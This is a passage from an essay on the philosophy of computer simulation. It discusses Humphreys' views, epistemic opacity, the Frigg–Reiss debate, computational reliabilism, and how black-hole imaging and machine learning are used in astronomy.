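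On this definition, a file of code isn't a simulation until a machine runs it. A full simulation also requires the device to present the solutions in a suitable order. A graph of the two populations against time shows the predators peaking after the prey. A graph of the same numbers with one population plotted against the other shows a closed loop, which makes it obvious that the cycle repeats exactly. Ariga thinks Humphreys separates the computation from its display because people can understand the same result much better in one form than in another, a difference that philosophers miss if they consider only what is possible in principle.

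Ramón Alvarado objects to the words "correctly represents". In *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments* (2020), a doctoral dissertation whose committee included Humphreys, he argues that a simulation based on a badly mistaken theory is still a simulation, just as an aeroplane that fails to take off is still an aeroplane. Alvarado's 2023 definition, which the encyclopedia quotes, requires only that what a simulation solves be "designed or hypothesized to mimic another system or process".

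He is surely right that a failed simulation is still a simulation. If a program predicts that the fish will flourish and they die out, people would call it a bad simulation of the fish, and they would need to call it a simulation to say what was wrong with it. Humphreys could accept the change without giving up much by treating his definition as an account of successful simulation.

Alvarado's larger claim, made in a 2022 article with the same title as his dissertation, is that simulations are instruments rather than models or experiments. A model doesn't run itself, and simulating an experiment is different from performing it. He also argues that people can trust the theory of optics without trusting a particular telescope. Similarly, confidence in a set of equations doesn't automatically extend to a program, because programmers must replace continuous equations with discrete steps and write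 code for a particular machine. The growing swings in the predator–prey example show how this translation can go wrong.

This supports Humphreys' comparison between computers and microscopes, although a microscope takes something in from the specimen. Alvarado admits in a note to the article that simulations don't register effects directly from their surroundings, but suggests that they may not be so different from a digital thermometer. However, a digital thermometer has a sensor, and a simulation without one can be an instrument for working out consequences but not for detecting things.

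### Explanation and agent-based models

In a 2005 review, Thagard called the book "an excellent philosophical appraisal" of what computers do in science. Humphreys took most of his examples from physics, but Thagard found that the book's conclusions also held up well in psychology and neuroscience, where he had built computational models himself. Theories in those fields describe mechanisms with so many interacting parts that nobody can work out the consequences without a computer.

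But he also saw an important difference in cognitive science, where most researchers think that minds and brains compute, whereas nobody thinks that a planet computes its orbit. A program can therefore be a theory of what the brain is doing as well as a way to get results from that theory. If these researchers are right, computation does more in cognitive science than extend anyone's mathematical ability.

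Thagard suspected that Humphreys undervalued explanation compared with prediction, even in physics. Researchers in psychology and neuroscience use models mainly to show how a mechanism could produce something. Lappi similarly argues that templates can be valuable for unifying theories even when they predict little. One of his examples is work by Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt. They defined coherence as the problem of sorting ideas into accepted and rejected ones so as to satisfy as many weighted constraints as possible. They abstracted this from research on neural networks and used it to unify theories of how people judge hypotheses, draw analogies and form impressions of others. Volterra's equations also explained how fish populations could fluctuate with no outside cause, at a time when ecologists tended to look for one.

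Humphreys is much less favourable to agent-based models. Thomas Schelling's well-known model of segregation, described in the encyclopedia, for example, places squares of two colours on a chessboard, each with a preferred proportion of neighbours of its own colour. The board becomes fully segregated after several rounds, whether the preference is strong or mild. According to Ariga, Humphreys allowed that such models might overcome some difficulties of template-based models, but doubted that they help people understand social phenomena (section 4.6). Ariga found this inconsistent because agent-based models also extend human abilities, and argued that if Humphreys doubts that they provide understanding, he should ask the same question about equation-based models.

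Thagard shared the doubts, at least about economics, where he thought the agents had even less psychology than those in standard economic theory. He proposed giving them more realistic thoughts and emotions. He also reports the principle behind Humphreys' position, that a simple mechanism helps people understand a system only if there is good reason to think it corresponds to something real there. Schelling's model shows why this selective realism matters. Strong and mild preferences both lead to segregation, so one can't tell from a city's segregation which kind its residents have.

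In 2009 Humphreys called the brevity of his discussion "a major deficiency of the book". He wrote that running an agent-based model often produces large-scale patterns that people couldn't get any other way and that take new concepts to describe. But he didn't say that his doubts about understanding were mistaken.

Ariga's charge is partly fair. The principle applies equally to Volterra's equations, because something other than the end of fishing might have changed the Adriatic catch. But Humphreys could have defended himself by pointing to a practical difference. With the predator–prey equations, a line of algebra shows why fishing favours the prey, so people can see which assumptions the result depends on. With many agent-based models, they have to change the rules and run the program again, and may still not know why the pattern appeared.

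## Do computer simulations raise new philosophical problems?

People can check a short calculation by going through its steps, but many simulations can't be checked this way. Humphreys introduced the term epistemic opacity for this. In a passage that Beisbart (2021) quotes in *Opacity thought through*, he called the link between the initial and final states of many simulations epistemically opaque because people can't directly inspect and verify most of the steps in between (pp. 147–148).

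In 2009 Humphreys defined a process as epistemically opaque to X at a time t if, at t, X doesn't know all the elements of the process that matter to justifying the result. He defined a process as essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

Ordinary opacity is common and often temporary. The twenty-step pendulum calculation is opaque to someone who has seen only the answer, until they work through it with a pencil. Essential opacity doesn't go away with effort, and it affects everyone with the same nature as X. A processor that performs a billion operations a second performs 3.6 trillion in an hour. Checking them at one per second, without sleeping, would take one person about 114,000 years and a thousand people more than a century. In a large research team, by contrast, no one person understands everything, but somebody understands each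 part.

### The dispute with Frigg and Reiss

By the late 2000s many philosophers thought that simulation called for new accounts of knowledge, of meaning and even of what exists. Frigg and Reiss disagreed in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, concluding that simulations "raise few if any new philosophical problems". Humphreys' reply followed in the same 2009 issue of the journal *Synthese*. As Durán (2018) explains in *Computer simulations in science and engineering*, Frigg and Reiss didn't doubt that simulation was new and important for science. They thought philosophers had wrongly inferred that it must be new for philosophy too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their main argument, which goes roughly like this:

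1. A simulation is informative about a system if its model suits the system and the computer solves the model's equations accurately enough.
2. Whether a model suits a system is a question about models in general, with or without computers.
3. Whether a solution is accurate enough is a question for mathematics.
4. So simulation raises no new problem about scientific knowledge.

Humphreys agreed that work on models helps to explain simulation, but he argued that simulation also raises new philosophical problems. He pointed out that a mathematical development can raise such problems, as non-Euclidean geometry did. He named four issues that he thought the older work on models had missed.

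Besides opacity, simulations raise a new problem about how scientists apply a model. Scientists can know what every term in an equation means and still be unable to get a prediction from it, and whether they can solve it often depends on how they write it. Philosophers had usually described a theory either as a set of axioms or as a family of models that stays the same however it is written down. Humphreys thought both accounts left out the work of getting results on a real machine. Frigg and Reiss found this puzzling because simulation doesn't contradict either account. They seem right about that, but both accounts could still be incomplete.

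His third issue is the real time that a computation takes. In an example of Durán's, a simulation represents a year of the atmosphere's behaviour and takes ten days to run. Those ten days determine whether anyone can use it as a forecast, because a prediction has to be available before the event, even though a late result would still be a deduction.

The last issue is the difference between what is possible in practice and what is possible only in principle. Frigg and Reiss imagined a future computer that could calculate every state "in no time at all", which Humphreys called a "philosophical fantasy". He accepted arguments about what is possible in principle for some purposes, such as showing that nobody could ever know something. But he thought philosophers who ask what scientists can know shouldn't assume scientists have abilities they lack. He compared this to economists replacing perfectly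 rational agents with more realistic ones.

The four issues overlap a good deal. If people had unlimited time and memory, they could check every step, and it wouldn't matter how long a program took. So most of the disagreement is about whether the philosophy of science should take such limits into account. A book about how scientists extend their abilities could hardly ignore these limits.

### What would a formula change?

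Frigg and Reiss compared an ordinary pendulum with a double pendulum. They argued that the lack of a formula for the second doesn't change how its equations relate to the world, because the symbols for angles and lengths mean the same thing however anyone solves the equations. Humphreys replied that this is true of what the equations mean, but that applying them involves more than their meaning.

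Frigg and Reiss also imagined mathematicians introducing a new class of functions that solved a currently intractable model. They argued that this wouldn't change the model's relation to the world either. Humphreys answered that it would, because the relation between the model and its application would no longer be opaque.

That seems too quick. A formula is little use for prediction until someone can work out its values, and people usually do this numerically. Even the cosine in the single pendulum's formula normally comes from a calculator, which approximates it by steps that few users know. People can trust the answer because mathematicians have proved a lot about cosines, including how large the error in an approximation can be. New functions for the double pendulum would help if people could prove similar things about them. Trust therefore depends on whether anyone can put a limit on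 the error, and having a formula doesn't guarantee that.

Frigg and Reiss are right that the equations would mean the same thing, though scientists could have different reasons to believe the results, as Humphreys says. Frigg and Reiss could reply that these reasons are mathematical, so their argument depends on whether people can separate the mathematics from the rest.

### Checking the mathematics and checking the model

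Engineers call checking the mathematics "verification" and checking the model "validation." The philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that people can't cleanly separate the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he points out that modellers often choose equations as a compromise between what describes the system best and what a computer can handle. Sometimes they choose equations whose flaws cancel the errors from calculating in steps.

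The predator–prey program illustrates this. Suppose the real fish populations go through small, steady cycles. With steps of 0.1, the simplest rule wrongly makes small swings grow, while a limit on the prey's food makes them shrink. If the modeller sets that limit, K, at about 153, the two effects cancel and the program's small swings stay the same size. In an exact solution of the same equations, each swing would be about 30 per cent smaller than the one before. The program therefore matches the fish populations even though its equations are wrong for them and it solves those equations badly.

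In this case the modeller could find the mistake by running the program again with smaller steps. In a large climate model, smaller steps may take too much computing time, and the modellers may have adjusted the equations to suit the larger steps. A good match with observations then supports the equations and method together, but doesn't show that either is right by itself.

The encyclopedia concludes that Frigg and Reiss's argument fails here. Their division into two separate questions does seem to fail, but this doesn't show that the resulting problem is new, since people were already simplifying equations to make them solvable before computers. Winsberg had earlier listed three features of simulation: it often starts from accepted theory, it relies on many techniques that don't come from theory, and people can't fully check its results against observation. Frigg and Reiss replied that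 pencil-and-paper modelling has all three. Winsberg answered that having them all at once is new, a fairly modest kind of novelty.

Durán takes a middle position. He doubts that any new method could force philosophers to rewrite the philosophy of science, but he counts it as novel when simulation gives an old problem a new meaning. Humphreys admitted he had no general test for what counts as philosophical, and left readers to judge what was new. His best candidate for a new problem is probably essential opacity, because earlier modellers or their colleagues could usually go through the whole calculation. Computer-assisted proofs can be essentially opaque too, but this isn't much of a problem for Humphreys, because he was defending the novelty of computational science in general.

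### Humans working with machines

Humphreys connects all four issues to the anthropocentric predicament, the difficulty of judging methods that exceed human abilities. Philosophers have long asked how people can understand the world from a human point of view, but Humphreys argues that until recently people relied on representations designed for human minds. A simulation must suit the computer as well as its users, so parts of it may be easy for the machine to process but hard for a person to follow.

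Humphreys distinguishes a hybrid scenario, in which machines do at least part of the science and humans deal with the results, from an automated scenario, in which science is completely automatic. Philosophers have to consider human abilities only in the hybrid scenario, where someone at least has to read the output. Humphreys found the automated scenario more interesting, but in 2009 he expected the hybrid one to last for the near term and limited his paper to it. The predicament belongs to the hybrid scenario because it is about what humans can understand.

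Some opacity may be avoidable. Julian Newman regards opacity as a symptom of bad software engineering and argues that people can find and correct errors in software built from well-designed modules. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because programmers deliberately hide the details of one level from people working on another. Modules help people find mistakes, but they don't make it possible to check trillions of operations by hand.

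Opacity also depends on who the agent X is. Beisbart suggests that the agent might now be a person and a computer together, but leaves open what opacity would mean for such an agent. The computer could keep a record of every step, so the pair might in some sense know them all. But the person would still need a reason to trust the computer. Toon's Martian raises a similar problem, because its microscope eye was not made more accurate by being part of its perception.

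### Does opacity mean more than too many steps?

Beisbart thinks Humphreys' definition of opacity is unclear about which elements of a computation matter. Scientists can often know large elements, such as the state of the climate at a given time. Single additions are too numerous to know, but it isn't obvious that anyone needs to know each one. Durán and Formanek avoid this dilemma by treating a simulation as a long argument for its result, which is opaque to someone who can't access and survey all its steps. Nobody can check the whole argument by hand, however they divide it into steps.

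Beisbart objects that this is only the familiar problem of verification, and that checking the steps isn't enough for understanding. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant detail of a simulation's computations and has checked them all. She may still not know which earlier steps explain a particular value, or what would have happened if one of those steps had been different.

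He therefore defines a method as opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. He means scientists who have set up the method and just used it for the first time. One of his examples is the British climate model HadCM3, which projected a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists can explain this result by citing the model's starting state, its equations and evidence that the program solves them properly. But they find it very difficult to say how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently.

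Scientists could change the program and run it again, but this can take a lot of computing time. Beisbart cites a measurement in which a low-resolution version of the model took about four hours of processor time to simulate one month. At that rate, 110 years would take about 220 days. He adds that scientists who learn from repeated runs often get only a qualitative sense of what would change.

A simulation can be opaque in one of these senses but not the other. People can understand why fishing favours the prey without checking every step of a long predator–prey run. Someone could also check a short run of a complicated program by hand and still be unable to predict what a small change would do. Beisbart's definition is closer to what scientists usually mean when they complain that a simulation is opaque. But whether anyone should believe a result that people can't check matters more for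 Humphreys' argument about evidence.

### Should anyone trust an opaque result?

Durán and Formanek answer with computational reliabilism, a version of the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a reliable espresso machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow. Similarly, they argue, researchers can justifiably believe a simulation's results if it usually gives trustworthy ones, even without following what happens inside it.

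Standard reliabilists don't require people to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do want researchers to have reasons for thinking so, and they list four sources:

- verification and validation;
- robustness analysis, in which researchers see whether different models give the same result;
- the record of past successes and failures;
- expert knowledge, which they consider fairly weak by itself.

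One example of robustness analysis is a comparison of two simulations of epidemics in Italy. One simulation followed individual people through a detailed model of Italian society, while the other divided the population among the cells of a grid. If such different models agree, their shared result is less likely to come from a peculiarity of either one, though both could still share a mistaken assumption about how the disease spreads.

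Researchers then need a reason to trust the tests, and perhaps a further reason to trust that reason. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain ends. People could ask the same question about their senses, so this isn't a special weakness of simulation.

Other philosophers have suggested that people can trust simulations unless they have a reason not to, much as they trust their senses or what other people tell them. John Symons and Ramón Alvarado argued against this in 2019. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think trust in mathematics, or in the experts who build a simulation, doesn't automatically carry over to the simulation. Nobody assumes that a person is good at mathematics just because the rules of mathematics are reliable. They also argue that the modellers' skill isn't enough, because philosophers need to explain how a scientist who relies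 on an opaque simulation differs from someone who believes an oracle.

The encyclopedia's 2026 revision reports that philosophers and practitioners now accept that simulations are opaque. It expresses more doubt about whether computational reliabilism solves the problem, citing work by Symons and Jack Horner on software errors. A program with 27 yes-or-no choices in a row can have more than 130 million paths through it, and testers can't try every path in most scientific software. Symons and Horner argue that errors aren't spread randomly among the paths, so testing a sample doesn't give a dependable error rate for the rest.

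This is a good reason not to trust a new simulation by default, but it doesn't make a track record worthless. If meteorologists run the same program every day and compare its forecasts with the weather, they learn how often it is right in conditions like those they have seen, but much less about how it would behave in a climate nobody has observed. Durán and Formanek's approach therefore works best where researchers can keep checking the results, and Symons and Alvarado's warning matters most for predictions that can't be checked this way.

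### Black holes

The Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes around the world, produces images of black holes from very incomplete data. Many images would fit these data, so imaging programs must fill the gaps with assumptions, for example about how smooth the image should be. As Doboszewski and Elder (2026) describe in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, researchers use several imaging methods and trust only the features that appear across them. They accept the famous ring, but not the positions of the bright spots on it.

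These imaging methods don't depend on simulations of the black hole's surroundings. But physicists interpret the images by comparing them with simulations of hot plasma in strong gravity. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, the telescope's researchers tested such models against eleven observational constraints. None of the standard models satisfied all eleven, although two satisfied the nine that didn't concern changes over time. Six less standard models seemed to pass every test, but each failed at least one when the researchers ran longer simulations.

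The researchers couldn't tell whether the physics was incomplete, a measurement was wrong or the numerical methods were at fault. Winsberg described this kind of entanglement. Doboszewski and Elder find this opacity worrying because scientists don't know which features of the models account for their successes and failures. By contrast, a clear class of models does reproduce the properties of M87*, the other black hole the telescope has imaged. Nobody can follow every step of those simulations either, so the number of steps can't explain the trouble with Sagittarius A*. Beisbart's definition fits this case better than Humphreys' does.

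Doboszewski and Elder are less worried about machine learning, which astronomers want to use because they collect data faster than they can analyse it. They describe a project in which volunteers identified 1,488 asteroid trails in images from the Hubble Space Telescope. A program trained on these classifications then found 2,487 more possible trails, of which scientists confirmed 1,701. The checking mattered, since nearly a third of the possible trails were not confirmed. But nobody needed to know how the program made its choices, because people could look at the images and reject its mistakes.

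For opaque methods in general, they require varied training data, attention to possible biases, and tests in areas that scientists have already explored by other means. Varied data matters in practice. In one cosmology project, a program estimated the density of matter in the universe to within 10 per cent from a single simulated galaxy, but failed when researchers gave it galaxies from a different set of simulations.

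If these conditions hold, Doboszewski and Elder think astronomers can use opaque machine learning to monitor familiar black holes at familiar resolutions. Beyond that range, they also require agreement with independent methods, which Humphreys' overlap argument doesn't require. PRIMO, a machine-learning method that produced an image of M87* about twice as sharp as the original, doesn't meet this extra condition. Its developers trained it on 30,720 snapshots from plasma simulations that they set up using earlier results about the black hole's mass, so its agreement with earlier images is not fully independent evidence. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that astronomers shouldn't rely on details finer than the telescope can resolve, because astronomers can't check those details independently.
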